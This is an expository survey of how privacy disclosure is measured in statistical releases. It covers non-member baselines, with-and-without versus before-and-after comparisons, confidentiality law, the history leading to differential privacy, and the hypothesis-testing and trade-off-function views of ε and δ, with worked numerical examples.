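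Comparing what happens with and without a person's record can be hard when the release is a single exact number. Kifer and colleagues imagine a release that counts the 52-year-old women in a census, giving 523 with a respondent called Jessie and 522 without her. What an attacker learns about Jessie from 523 depends on what the attacker knows about the other 522, and experts disagree on what to assume. Differential privacy avoids the question by making the mechanism random and limiting how much more likely any output can be with her record than without it. Researchers who want to measure a real attack need another way to approximate what would have happened without the person's record.

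### Scoring an attack on people left out

Paul Francis and David Wagner, in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, propose what they call the non-member framework. They take some people out of the original dataset, then try to predict each one's secret from what an attacker would know about them, using the best analysis they can run on the remaining records. The share of these predictions that are right is the baseline. An attack on the actual release has to do better than this for the same targets, and they measure its gain as a share of the possible gain:

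$$\frac{\text{attack precision} - \text{baseline precision}}{1 - \text{baseline precision}}.$$

An attack that is right 75% of the time against a baseline of 50% scores 0.5, and so does one that is right 97% of the time against a baseline of 94%.

They tried this on the records of 10,127 bank customers, removing 3,039 and fitting simple models to the rest. When the attacker knew everything else about a customer, the baseline for revolving balance was about 100%, probably because this balance is the credit limit minus the unused credit, and the attacker knew both. For four of the six categorical attributes, the models also reached perfect precision when doubtful cases were skipped. An attack can therefore be right every time without drawing on its targets' own records.

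Several well-known attribute attacks look much weaker against such baselines. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They used the model in reverse to guess a genetic marker from a patient's dose and demographic details, and their guesses were 22% more accurate than guesses from published population frequencies. They also ran the attack on patients whose records were not used to train the model, but it was only 3% more accurate for patients in the training data. Most of the 22% came from the general relationship between genes and dose, which also holds for patients outside the training data. Francis and Wagner call the remaining 3% negligible, but an average gain of 3% could still hide a few patients whom the model exposed completely.

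Another attack, from 2017, reconstructed people's movements from hourly counts of phones in each area and matched 73% to 91% of each person's trace. Francis and Wagner object that it gave credit for places the attacker already knew. If people spend ten hours a day at home and eight at work, those two places make up 75% of a trace. They could not get the original data to check this. The US Census Bureau's first attack on its 2010 tables has a similar weakness, since anyone could guess race and ethnicity about as precisely by picking the majority group in each census block.

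The choice of baseline can determine whether an attack counts as a disclosure. To set the baseline, earlier researchers removed the target and ran the attack on a release made from the remaining records. Francis and Wagner instead predict directly from the unprotected remaining records. When they made synthetic data from the bank records, the older method gave a baseline of roughly 20% for the revolving balance, and theirs gave about 100%. They prefer the higher figure because a low baseline makes harmless attacks look serious and hides when an agency has protected its data more than necessary.

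But the older method is closer to Kifer and colleagues' with-and-without comparison, which runs the same mechanism in both cases. Suppose an attack on the synthetic data found the right balance for 60% of the customers in the data and 20% of those left out. The customers' own records would have caused the difference, yet the release would still pass against a baseline of 100%. That baseline is the success rate of an analyst with the raw records, which no attacker has.

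### When records depend on each other

All these baselines assume that people left out of the data have no connection with those who remain. If Nate is absent but Mary, whose data are identical, is present, an attacker who finds Mary's record also learns about Nate, which inflates the baseline. Francis and Wagner suggest removing near-duplicates too, or using models that do not memorize single records. To test the models, they duplicated 10%, 50% and then all of the bank records. The duplicates changed the baseline noticeably for only two attributes, but they warn that the method is not foolproof.

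In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised the deeper objection that one person's participation can affect other people's records, so deleting her record may leave traces of her in the data. For example, someone who joins a social network may introduce two friends, and the link between them remains after she closes her account. Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that nobody can guarantee both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data were generated.

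Suppose Elif and the three relatives she lives with answer a randomized-response survey about a disease so contagious that either all four have it or none do. Each uses the 3/4 spinner, and all four say "yes". Each "yes" triples the attacker's odds that Elif has the disease, so the four answers raise them by a factor of 81, from 1:99 to 81:99, or from a probability of 1% to 45%. Without her answer, the other three would have raised the odds by a factor of 27, to a probability of about 21%. The with-and-without factor is only 3, the same as if she lived alone, while the before-and-after factor is 81.

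In log-odds the two comparisons differ by one term. Write L for the log-odds the attacker gives to the secret:

$$L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{prior}} = (L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}}) + (L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{prior}}).$$

The left side is the before-and-after change, and the first bracket is the with-and-without change. The last bracket is what the attacker would have learned about the person from everyone else's data. For Elif, the three terms are ln 81, ln 3 and ln 27.

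The last bracket is zero when the attacker regards the target's data as independent of everyone else's. A release made without her record then depends only on other people's data and on chance, so it gives the attacker no information about her. The posterior without her record therefore equals the prior, and the two comparisons give the same result. They also agree for the informed attacker, who learns nothing from a release based on the other records. This attacker would have known about Elif's relatives from the start, and the prior would have been close to 100%.

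Independence is a strong assumption, because it also fails when the attacker is uncertain about people in general. Suppose an attacker thinks a smoker's chance of lung cancer is either 1% or 16%, with both equally likely, so the prior for Alice, a smoker, is 8.5%. Each other smoker's diagnosis is evidence about the common rate, and therefore about Alice. If a large study then shows that the rate is 16%, the attacker's probability for her nearly doubles, whether or not she took part. An attacker who already knew the rate would learn nothing about Alice from the other smokers. So the comparisons agree only for attackers who already know whatever the data can show about people in general.

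The contagious household and the smoking study have the same mathematical form, yet most people would probably call only the household's case a breach. Defenders of the with-and-without comparison can answer that Elif could not have stopped her relatives from responding. They can also protect the whole household, since De Fondeville notes that the privacy unit, the entity whose data the guarantee covers, may be a household instead of a person. Dwork and Naor show that a mechanism that limits the change for one person to a factor of e^ε limits it for a group of c people to e^(cε). Protecting four relatives together as strongly as one person therefore requires a quarter of the original ε, and so more noise. In a social network, the group often has no obvious boundary. Kifer and Machanavajjhala later co-wrote, with others, a 2022 paper that recommends the with-and-without comparison for the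 US census.

### What confidentiality laws require

US census law bans any publication that would identify "data furnished by a particular establishment or individual". On a plain reading, this ban fits the with-and-without comparison, because an inference about someone who furnished no data cannot identify data they furnished. But the law does not specify a measure of risk, and the 1978 working group observed that reading such statutes literally would stop or drastically reduce the flow of federal statistics. The group wrote that, in practice, agencies were expected to keep the probability of disclosure very low, however they defined disclosure.

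Some statisticians still use Dalenius's broader sense of disclosure. The American Statistical Association includes "inferential disclosure" in its list of privacy terms and defines it much as Dalenius did, so Alice's case can count as a disclosure. Kifer and colleagues complain that the traditional literature did not separate inferences that depend on a respondent's own data from those that anyone could make without that data.

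The dispute became heated after the Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. In 2022 Hotz and colleagues called for a moratorium on the method. They proposed judging releases by absolute risk, the probability that an attacker both matches a released record to the right person and infers that person's secret. Jarmin and colleagues, most of them Census Bureau staff writing in their own names, replied with thirteen requirements for any measure of risk. One is that a worthless release, such as a heavily distorted population total, should count as nearly harmless. Absolute risk fails this requirement because it ignores what the attacker could infer before seeing the release. Jarmin and colleagues found that no approach meets all thirteen requirements, but the with-and-without comparison meets the most and absolute risk the fewest.

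One of their requirements, however, is that a measure should not treat general statistical knowledge as a breach of confidentiality. This requirement rules out the before-and-after comparison from the start, so the scoring could hardly have favoured it. They argue that harmful general knowledge calls for a different kind of decision. They write that if foreign intelligence agencies were using a census product to manipulate elections, the Bureau would probably withdraw it on policy grounds, even though nobody's answers had leaked.

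In Europe, the argument depends on the definition of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person. Francis and Wagner reason that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of someone who is absent from it, because that person cannot be identified in it. They have weaker support for using a baseline. A 2014 opinion by European data protection authorities lists inference "with significant probability" as a danger but does not specify what to compare the probability with. Francis and Wagner rely on a passage about swapped values, according to which only "probabilistic inference" remains possible after protection.

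De Fondeville, of the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, took a similar position in August 2026. He argues that the GDPR and the Swiss data protection act regulate the processing of collected personal data, and that a data protection authority should therefore assess only the change in belief due to a person's own record. He treats what the figures reveal about everyone who shares Alice's characteristics, and whether publishing them is warranted, as a separate question.

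## Definitions of privacy that led to differential privacy

Differential privacy is based on comparing releases with and without one person's data, but the work that led to it began by comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a release. Between 2000 and 2006, computer scientists proposed a series of definitions and found that the early ones missed serious disclosures.

### Measuring privacy by the amount of noise

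*Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Agrawal and Srikant, 2000) extended Warner's approach from yes/no answers to numbers. Each customer adds a random number to their true age or salary and sends the company only the sum. The company knows the distribution of the random numbers and uses it to estimate the distribution of the true values. It starts by assuming that all values are equally common, then repeatedly updates this estimate by applying Bayes' rule to every sum, until the estimate stops changing. Each customer's random number stays the same if the company asks again, so the company can't average it out by asking repeatedly.

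Agrawal and Srikant measured privacy by how closely the data collector could estimate a true value. If the collector can be 95% confident that the value lies in some interval, the width of that interval is the amount of privacy at 95% confidence. Adding noise drawn uniformly from between −25 and 25 years to a person's age gives 50 years of privacy at 100% confidence and 47.5 years at 95%. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ gives 3.92σ at 95%.

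These widths depend only on the noise, but the company also learns how the true values are distributed, which can help it narrow the range for each one. Agrawal and Aggarwal gave an example in *On the Design and Quantification of Privacy Preserving Data Mining Algorithms* (2001). Half the true values lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the other half between 4 and 5, and the noise is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The interval measure gives a privacy of 2. But a company that has worked out the two clusters knows that any sum up to 2 comes from the lower one and any sum from 3 upwards from the upper one. It can always place the true value in an interval of width 1, and a sum of −0.5 narrows this to between 0 and 0.5.

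Agrawal and Aggarwal replaced the interval with an entropy-based measure that takes the data into account. This measure is the width of the interval over which a uniformly distributed value would be equally uncertain. In the example, it is 2 before the company sees the sum and 0.84 on average afterwards, a loss of 58%.

An average can still hide a rare disclosure. In *Randomization in Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, Evfimievski used the same example and considered customers who want to hide that their value is at most 0.01. The prior probability of such a value is 0.5%. If the sum is −0.99 or less, the true value must be at most 0.01, so the posterior probability is 100%. This happens to about one record in 80,000, which is too rare to have much effect on the average loss.

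### Limiting the worst change in belief

Rare outputs can expose far more people when the data are shopping baskets. In another of Evfimievski's examples, a shop collects ten million baskets, each with ten items chosen from 10,000 products. Before sending a basket, the customer's software has an 80% chance of replacing each item with a random product. In the original data, 1% of baskets contain three particular products and another 5% contain exactly two of them. All three survive in about 800 of the 100,000 baskets that had them, and random replacement creates the same combination in only about 14 others. A shop that sees the three products together in an altered basket can therefore be about 98% sure that the customer really chose them, up from 1% before seeing the basket.

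Evfimievski and three co-authors had responded to such cases in 2002 by setting a ceiling, such as 50%, on the posterior probability of any item in a basket. To choose the noise, they needed to know roughly how common the products were. They also had to decide which facts were sensitive, and protecting too many would have ruined the data. In tests on visits to the 1998 football World Cup website and purchases from a mail-order shop, they aimed for a 50% ceiling, and the highest posteriors were 53.2% and 55.4%.

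Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant (2003) found a way to limit privacy breaches without any knowledge of the data. For any fact Q about a person's record, a ρ₁-to-ρ₂ breach occurs when the prior probability of Q is at most ρ₁ and some output raises the posterior to at least ρ₂, as in the jump from 1% to 98%. Checking every fact against every possible prior is impossible, so they looked for a property of the randomization itself that rules out such breaches.

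The property concerns the probability p(x → y) that a true record x produces the output y. A randomization is at most γ-amplifying if, for every output, no record is more than γ times as likely to produce it as any other record. The proof that γ limits the growth of the odds takes only a few steps. For a given output y, let m be the smallest of the probabilities p(x → y), which must be above zero. All the others are then at most γm, and Bayes' rule gives

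$$\frac{P(Q \mid y)}{P(\text{not } Q \mid y)} = \frac{\sum_{x \in Q} P(x)\,p(x \to y)}{\sum_{x \notin Q} P(x)\,p(x \to y)} \le \frac{\gamma m\,P(Q)}{m\,P(\text{not } Q)} = \gamma\,\frac{P(Q)}{P(\text{not } Q)}.$$

The odds of any fact can therefore grow by at most a factor of γ, whatever the prior. A ρ₁-to-ρ₂ breach is impossible if

$$\gamma < \frac{\rho_2\,(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1\,(1-\rho_2)},$$

which is the posterior odds of the breach divided by its prior odds. Gehrke, in *Statistical Privacy For Privacy Preserving Information Sharing*, works out the case of a jump from 5% to 50%, where the threshold is 19. A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 19, so with γ = 19 the posterior can reach at most 50%. To prevent a jump from 1% to 98%, γ must be below 4,851. The basket scheme raises the odds of the three products by a factor of more than 5,000, so its γ is at least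 that large. Warner's spinner with p = 3/4 has γ = 3, and can raise a prior of 5% to no more than about 14%.

Both types of noise that Agrawal and Srikant used have an infinite γ. With noise between −1 and 1, a sum of −0.995 is possible if the true value is 0 and impossible if it is 0.5. With normal noise, every sum is possible, but the ratio of a sum's probabilities under two different true values grows without limit as the sum becomes more extreme.

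Amplification assumes that people are independent of each other and that each randomizes their own record. Boreale and Paolini's *Worst- and Average-Case Privacy Breaches in Randomization Mechanisms* later started from the same requirement, that no prior should permit a breach above a set level, and studied both single and repeated observations. When observations are repeated, the factors for separate outputs multiply, as they do for two spins of Warner's spinner.

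### Noisy answers from a trusted data holder

Randomizing every record separately adds a lot of noise. If a trusted organisation such as the hospital holds the accurate records, it can compute the answer first and add noise only once. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied this setting in 2003. Their database has one yes/no entry per person, and a query counts the "yes" entries in a chosen group. They proved that an attacker who can make unlimited queries can reconstruct nearly all the entries unless the noise is very large. They therefore asked how much noise would be enough if queries were limited.

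Dinur and Nissim (2003) defined privacy by a two-stage test. First, an attacker with limited computing time asks queries, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and then names a target entry. Next, the attacker receives every other entry and guesses the target's value. The mechanism is private if the guess is correct with probability less than 1/2 + δ. The entries are independent coin flips, so the other entries reveal nothing about the target, and a guess made without the query answers is correct with probability exactly 1/2.

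Unlike the measures for randomized records, this definition covers the informed attacker and the combined effect of many answers. The attacker also chooses the target after seeing the answers. A mechanism that published a few complete records would fail, because the attacker could choose one of the people exposed. But the definition assumes a prior of 50% for everyone, so it does not directly limit how much an attacker can learn about a rare diagnosis with a prior of 1%.

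Cynthia Dwork and Nissim extended the approach in 2004 to records with several yes/no attributes, including cases where different organisations hold different attributes. *Practical Privacy*, by Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005), allowed records of any type and queries that give each person any score between 0 and 1 and add up the scores. Its framework is called SuLQ, for "sub-linear queries", because it requires the number of queries to be small compared with the number of records.

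Their definition limits the change in log-odds. Take any person i and any yes/no fact f about that person's record. Let p₀ be the attacker's prior for f, and p_T the posterior after T answers and after the attacker has learned every other record. The mechanism is (ε, δ, T)-private if, for every such person and fact, every attacker who asks at most T queries, and every set of priors that treats people's records as independent,

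$$P\left[\ln\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \varepsilon\right] \le \delta.$$

The definition mentions only increases, but it also limits decreases, because "does not have HIV" is a fact too.

Blum and colleagues proved that adding normal noise to each answer meets this definition if the variance R of the noise satisfies

$$R > \frac{8\,T \ln^2(T/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 100 queries with ε = 1 and δ = 1/10,000, the noise variance R has to be about 153,000, which is a standard deviation of 391. If the database is a random sample of a million people from a population in which half have some characteristic, the number of people in the sample who have it varies by chance with a standard deviation of 500, so the noise added for privacy is smaller than the sampling error.

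The proof follows the attacker's log-odds from one answer to the next. An attacker who knows all the other records can subtract their contribution, which leaves the target's score, between 0 and 1, plus noise. Each answer adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to the log-odds. In the example, this step is at most about 0.0135 in either direction, except when the noise is extreme, and the steps have almost no upward drift on average. The log-odds would rise by 1.35 if all 100 steps went up by the maximum, but the steps go both up and down, as in a random walk, so the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. Azuma's inequality then bounds the probability that the log-odds move further than ε from the starting point.

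Blum and colleagues also gave a version without δ, using noise whose density falls off as e^(−|x|/R), with R > T/ε. Each step is then at most 1/R however extreme the noise is, so even T steps in the same direction stay within ε. The variance is 2R², so for 100 queries and ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 141, compared with 391 for normal noise. By these formulas, normal noise with δ = 1/10,000 has the smaller standard deviation only above about a thousand queries, because its standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of T, while the other grows in proportion to T.

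"Practical Privacy: The SuLQ Framework" builds longer computations from noisy sums, including k-means, a common method of sorting records into clusters. In each round, k-means counts the records nearest to each cluster centre and adds up their values in each column to find a new centre. With five clusters and ten columns, each round takes 55 queries, so a limit of 100 queries allows only one full round. The privacy of the whole computation follows from the limit on queries, so each method does not need a separate proof.

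### The 2006 definition

The 2006 version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork and colleagues, removed the attacker's beliefs from the definition of privacy. Its definition requires that, for every set of outputs, the mechanism's probabilities of producing an output in that set on two neighbouring datasets differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The paper called this ε-indistinguishability. Michael Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy", which Dwork first used in another paper the same year. The 2003 amplification rule, with γ = e^ε, is the special case in which all participants randomize their own records.

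Without the prior, a mechanism can be checked against the definition without assuming what attackers know or whether people's records are independent. The definition also leaves out the number of queries, because it treats an attacker's whole exchange with the data holder as one output. The factors for separate answers multiply, so their ε values add up. Two hospitals with some of the same patients could each publish results with ε = 0.5 without coordinating, and someone treated at both would still have a guarantee with ε = 1. The sum also holds when the attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, provided the data holder stops answering once the total reaches its limit. Researchers already knew this rule in 2006, but the paper did not state it in its general form until it was updated.

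The 2006 paper also extended the approach from sums to any function that returns numbers. The sensitivity S(f) of a function f is the most that f can change between neighbouring datasets. Adding Laplace noise with density proportional to e^(−ε|y|/S(f)) gives ε-differential privacy. This is because changing one record shifts the true answer by at most S(f), and a shift of that size changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε.

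Blum and colleagues had used the same type of noise in their version without δ, but they had increased it with the number of values in the answer. Suppose the hospital publishes a table that sorts patients into 1,000 cells by age, sex and district. In the earlier framework with normal noise, the noise in each cell grew with the square root of the number of cells, so it was about 32 times as large as for a single count. But adding or removing one patient changes only one cell, by one, so the sensitivity of the whole table is 1 and each cell needs only the noise for a single count. Some functions that are not sums also have a sensitivity of 1, such as the number of patients the hospital would have to add or remove before the data formed clean clusters.

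Adding noise once to an answer also causes much less error than adding it to every record. With the 3/4 spinner, for which ε = ln 3, the estimated number of HIV patients among 1,000 people has a standard error of about 27 due to the spinner. Laplace noise with the same ε has a standard deviation of 1.3. For a million people, the spinner's standard error rises to 866, while the standard deviation of the Laplace noise is still 1.3. However, adding noise only to the answer requires patients to trust the hospital with their true answers, which the spinner hides even from the interviewer.

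### How close the older definition comes

Dwork and colleagues showed that their condition is equivalent to a limit on how much an output can change an informed attacker's beliefs. Whatever the attacker's prior for the target's record, no output may change the probability of any possible record by more than a factor of e^ε in either direction. By Bayes' rule, a record's probability changes by a factor equal to the probability of the output given that record, divided by the output's average probability under the prior. If the output's probabilities given any two possible records are within a factor of e^ε of each other, then each is also within that factor of the average.

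For the converse, suppose the attacker considers only two records possible and gives the first a tiny prior. The output's average probability is then almost equal to its probability under the second record, so the limit on beliefs becomes a limit on the ratio of the two probabilities. The argument uses the 2006 convention that neighbouring datasets have the same size and differ in one entry. The updated paper counts adding or removing a record as one change, so replacing a record counts as two.

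The same argument with odds shows that the SuLQ definition with δ = 0 is equivalent to ε-differential privacy for the full set of T answers. The SuLQ definition allows only independent priors, but this admits no weaker mechanisms because those priors include every two-record prior the argument needs. The restriction does limit what the definition promises. In the example of Elif's household, where either everyone has the contagious disease or nobody does, the attacker in the SuLQ definition learns the relatives' records, which are enough to reveal hers. If the definition allowed priors that link the household, even a blank release would fail it, since learning the relatives' records would change the attacker's belief about Elif without any help from the mechanism.

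The 2006 condition avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of the same output under two neighbouring datasets, without involving a starting belief. But it does not limit what the relatives' answers reveal about Elif.

When δ is above zero, the SuLQ definition is weaker, because it allows large privacy losses as long as they are rare. A mechanism that publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the definition for every positive ε, because each person's chance of a large change is only δ. With a million people and δ = 1/10,000, it would expose about 100 of them.

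A much smaller δ avoids this with little extra noise. With δ = 1/10,000,000, the mechanism that publishes records would expose fewer than one person in a million on average, and the normal noise for 100 queries would have a standard deviation of 586 instead of 391. In 2006, Dwork and other co-authors introduced the (ε, δ) version of differential privacy, which again allows rare large losses and is closely related to the SuLQ definition. Dwork and colleagues advise keeping δ much smaller than one divided by the number of records, so that the guarantee has a similar meaning to the version without δ.

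## Differential privacy as a limit on tests and on beliefs

One formula covers both the 2006 condition and the later version with δ. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Researchers call differential privacy pure when δ is zero and approximate otherwise. The formula rules out exact answers. If the hospital publishes its true HIV count, the answer "two" is certain when Elif has HIV and impossible when she does not, so the formula fails for every ε and every δ below 1.

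### Neighbours, post-processing and composition

The 2006 convention for neighbouring datasets replaces one person's record, while the updated convention adds or removes a person. Sørensen and colleagues call the first "replace-one" or bounded differential privacy, and the second "add/remove-one" or unbounded differential privacy. Because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition, a mechanism with ε = 1 under add/remove-one has at most ε = 2 under replace-one.

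A replace-one guarantee does not imply an add-or-remove guarantee for any finite ε. Replace-one privacy only limits how much a mechanism's output can differ between datasets of the same size, so it lets a mechanism publish the exact number of records. An attacker who knows five of the hospital's patients and reads that there are six learns that the hospital treated someone else. The ε values of two releases are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same convention.

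Post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, because anything computed from a release keeps the same ε and δ. To prove this, Dwork and colleagues take any result of the later computation and collect all the releases that lead to it into a set S, to which the formula already applies. For example, S could contain every release after which an insurer refuses Elif. If her chance of refusal would be 10% without her record, ε = 1 keeps it to at most about 27% with her record. An attack is also a computation on the release, so the definition can limit attacks that nobody has invented yet.

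Under composition, the δ values of successive releases add up, as their ε values do. Kifer and colleagues contrast this with older rules such as k-anonymity, which requires each record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. Two tables that each satisfy k-anonymity can still expose individual records when someone combines them.

### Laplace noise on a count

Suppose the hospital adds Laplace noise to its HIV count with ε = 1. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the noise has density ½e^(−|y|) and a standard deviation of 1.4. The informed attacker knows that the true count is 2 if Elif has HIV and 1 if she does not. When the hospital publishes a number t, the likelihood ratio is

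$$\frac{e^{-|t-2|}}{e^{-|t-1|}}.$$

This ratio is e, about 2.7, for every t above 2 and 1/e for every t below 1. Between 1 and 2 it rises smoothly, passing 1 at t = 1.5. Published values of 2.1 and 40 are therefore equally strong evidence about Elif. If she has HIV, the published value is above 2 half the time and below 1, where it misleads the attacker, 18% of the time.

The hospital could instead use a whole-number version of this noise. Kifer and colleagues show that the attacker then faces the same likelihood ratios, with the same probabilities, as if Elif had answered by randomized response with the same ε. If ε = 1 and Elif has the diagnosis, the attacker's odds that she has it grow by a factor of e with probability 73% and shrink by that factor with probability 27%. Both methods protect Elif equally well against an informed attacker, but for a large hospital the noisy count is much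 more accurate than one estimated from randomized responses.

### The limit on beliefs

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, and under pure differential privacy no release has a likelihood ratio above e^ε. An informed attacker with prior p therefore ends with a posterior of at most

$$\frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest posterior from a 1% prior | Highest posterior from a 50% prior |
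|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20 | 16.9% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

The Laplace count reaches these values whenever the release is above 2. With ε = 10, its noise is so small that rounding the published number gives the true count 99.3% of the time. If the hospital divided the same ε equally among 1,000 different counts, each would have an ε of 0.01. An attacker would then reach the limit only if every count depended on Elif's record and the noise in all of them happened to go in the same direction.

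Kazan and colleagues also prove the converse. A mechanism that keeps every informed attacker within this limit, for every dataset, target and prior, must be ε-differentially private. The same is true of a mechanism that keeps the ratio of posterior to prior between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and of one that keeps the difference between posterior and prior within their limit. Critics who prefer absolute to relative changes in risk can therefore state pure differential privacy as an equivalent limit on absolute changes.

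An attacker who doesn't know everyone else's records can learn about Elif from other people's data, so limiting what her own record contributes requires a different proof. Kazan and Reiter assume that records are independent and obtain the same limits on the ratio. Kifer and colleagues allow any prior, including one that links people's records or is wrong. They compare the attacker's actual posterior with the posterior the attacker would reach if Elif's record were replaced by a random draw from what the attacker would believe about her after seeing everyone else's records. For every prior and every release, the two posteriors differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

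This choice of substitute makes a release look less revealing when people's records depend on each other. In the example of Elif's household and the contagious disease, the relatives' records determine hers, so the draw always reproduces her true record and the two posteriors are identical. Removing her answer, by contrast, lowered the posterior from 45% to 21%. Both comparisons stay within the limit of 3 for the 3/4 spinner, but with the substitute, her answer appears to have revealed nothing.

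### The limit on tests

The guarantee also limits anyone who tries to decide whether Elif's record was in the data. Suppose the attacker declares her a member whenever the release falls in some set S. The true positive rate is the probability of S when her record is in the dataset, and the false positive rate is its probability when it is not. Substituting these into the definition gives

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

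Swapping the roles of the two datasets gives a limit that matters at higher false positive rates:

$$\text{true positive rate} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \text{false positive rate}).$$

*Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) credits this testing view to Wasserman and Zhou (2010) and to Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath. Kifer and colleagues take the limits for pure differential privacy from Wasserman and Zhou and those for positive δ from Kairouz et al.

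With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a true positive rate of at most 0.27%. If the hospital ran the mechanism 1,000 times with Elif's record and 1,000 times without it, an attacker who raised one false alarm on average would detect her fewer than three times on average. For pure differential privacy, this limit on tests is equivalent to the limit on beliefs, because a positive result multiplies the attacker's odds that her record was included by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and that ratio is at most e^ε.

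The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. Kifer and colleagues calculate that at a false positive rate of 5%, the highest possible true positive rate is 14% for ε = 1, 37% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4. They add that a mechanism comes near 98% only if it uses its whole ε to expose one person's information, whereas most algorithms divide a large ε among many queries. A limit calculated from ε alone must hold for the worst mechanism with that ε, even if the data holder used a much safer one.

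### The trade-off function

In *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), Dong, Roth and Su replaced ε and δ with a whole curve. Let P be the distribution of releases without the target's record and Q the distribution with it. Their trade-off function gives the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach at each false positive rate α:

$$T(P, Q)(\alpha) = \inf\{\text{false negative rate of a test} : \text{its false positive rate} \le \alpha\}.$$

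A mechanism is f-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, this function is at least f(α) at every α. A higher curve means attackers make more mistakes. The highest possible curve is 1 − α, which an attacker achieves by flagging people at random. The best test flags the releases with the largest likelihood ratios, so the frequency of each ratio determines the curve.

As *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) recounts, (ε, δ)-differential privacy is the special case in which f(α) is the lowest false negative rate that the two limits on tests allow together. The first limit requires a rate of at least 1 − δ − αe^ε, and the second requires at least (1 − δ − α)/e^ε. The function takes whichever of these is larger, or zero if both are negative.

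On a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate, the two limits on tests are sloping lines. The best test on randomized response reaches these limits at every false positive rate. De Fondeville plots the curves for Laplace and normal noise beside such lines. For the noisy count with ε = 1, the best test reaches the limit at low false positive rates, such as 1%, where the limit is a true positive rate of 2.7%. At a false positive rate of 27%, the limit is 73%, but the best test reaches only 66%.

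Normal noise has a curve of its own, which *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) writes as

$$G_\mu(\alpha) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and μ is the most that one person can change the answer, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the hospital adds normal noise with standard deviation 1 to its count, then μ = 1. To raise a false alarm only 1% of the time when the true count is 1, the attacker has to set the threshold at 3.33, which is 2.33 above the true count. If the true count is 2, the release exceeds this threshold when the noise exceeds 1.33, so the test's power, or true positive rate, is about 9.2%.

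At a false positive rate of 0.1% the power is 1.8%, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 18 rather than 9. This factor grows without limit as the false positive rate falls. Normal noise therefore cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0 at any finite ε, but it does satisfy it for a continuous range of pairs (ε, δ) with δ above 0. For μ = 1 these include ε = 1 with δ = 0.127, ε = 3 with δ = 0.0015 and ε = 5 with δ = 0.0000006. A data holder would probably report a pair like the last one, because its δ is tiny. But a reader who knew only that pair could not rule out a test with 99% power at a false positive rate of 1%, which is more than ten times the true power. Kifer and colleagues conclude that a single pair is not very informative.

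The curves also make it easier to calculate the combined effect of many releases. For independent normal noise, the squares of the μ values add, so 100 counts with μ = 0.1 each have a combined μ of 1. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) describes a more general result from the work on trade-off functions. When a data holder combines many mechanisms that are each nearly perfectly private, the joint curve approaches a Gaussian one, whatever noise each mechanism used. This happens because the logarithms of the likelihood ratios add, and a sum of many small independent amounts is approximately normal.

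Kifer and colleagues applied this to the redistricting data from the 2020 US census, which contain millions of counts with whole-number normal noise. The Census Bureau tracked the total privacy loss in a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose single parameter ρ limits averages of powers of the likelihood ratio. It finally set ρ = 2.63, which corresponds to a μ of about 2.3. Kifer and colleagues simulated a million outcomes under each hypothesis for an attacker who knows every record except the target's.

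| False positive rate | Power of the best test on the actual noise | Limit implied by ρ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 70% |
| 5% | 74% | 95% |
| 10% | 84% | 96% |

Even the exact figures are high for an official release, and they concern only the narrow question of whether one person's record had been altered. They also assume that the attacker combines every relevant count and already has every other census record. An attacker without those records also has to guess the true totals.

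### What δ does to beliefs

The probability that an attacker's odds grow by more than a factor of e^ε can be larger than δ, so (ε, δ) does not mean "ε-differential privacy with probability 1 − δ", a common misreading that Kifer et al. and Kazan et al. both warn against. For example, the noisy count with μ = 1 has a δ of 12.7% at ε = 1. But if Elif has HIV, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is normally distributed with mean ½ and standard deviation 1, so the attacker's odds grow by more than a factor of e in 31% of cases. At ε = 5, the probability that the odds grow by more than a factor of e⁵ is still nearly six times δ.

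δ can be smaller than the probability that the likelihood ratio R exceeds e^ε, because a release above that limit counts only in part. Such a release contributes a fraction 1 − e^ε/R of its probability to δ. If R is twice e^ε, half of the probability counts, and if R is infinite, all of it does. δ therefore limits the probability of an infinite ratio but does not show whether infinite ratios occur. A δ of one in a million could come from normal noise, which never lets an attacker become certain, or from a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset once in a million runs.

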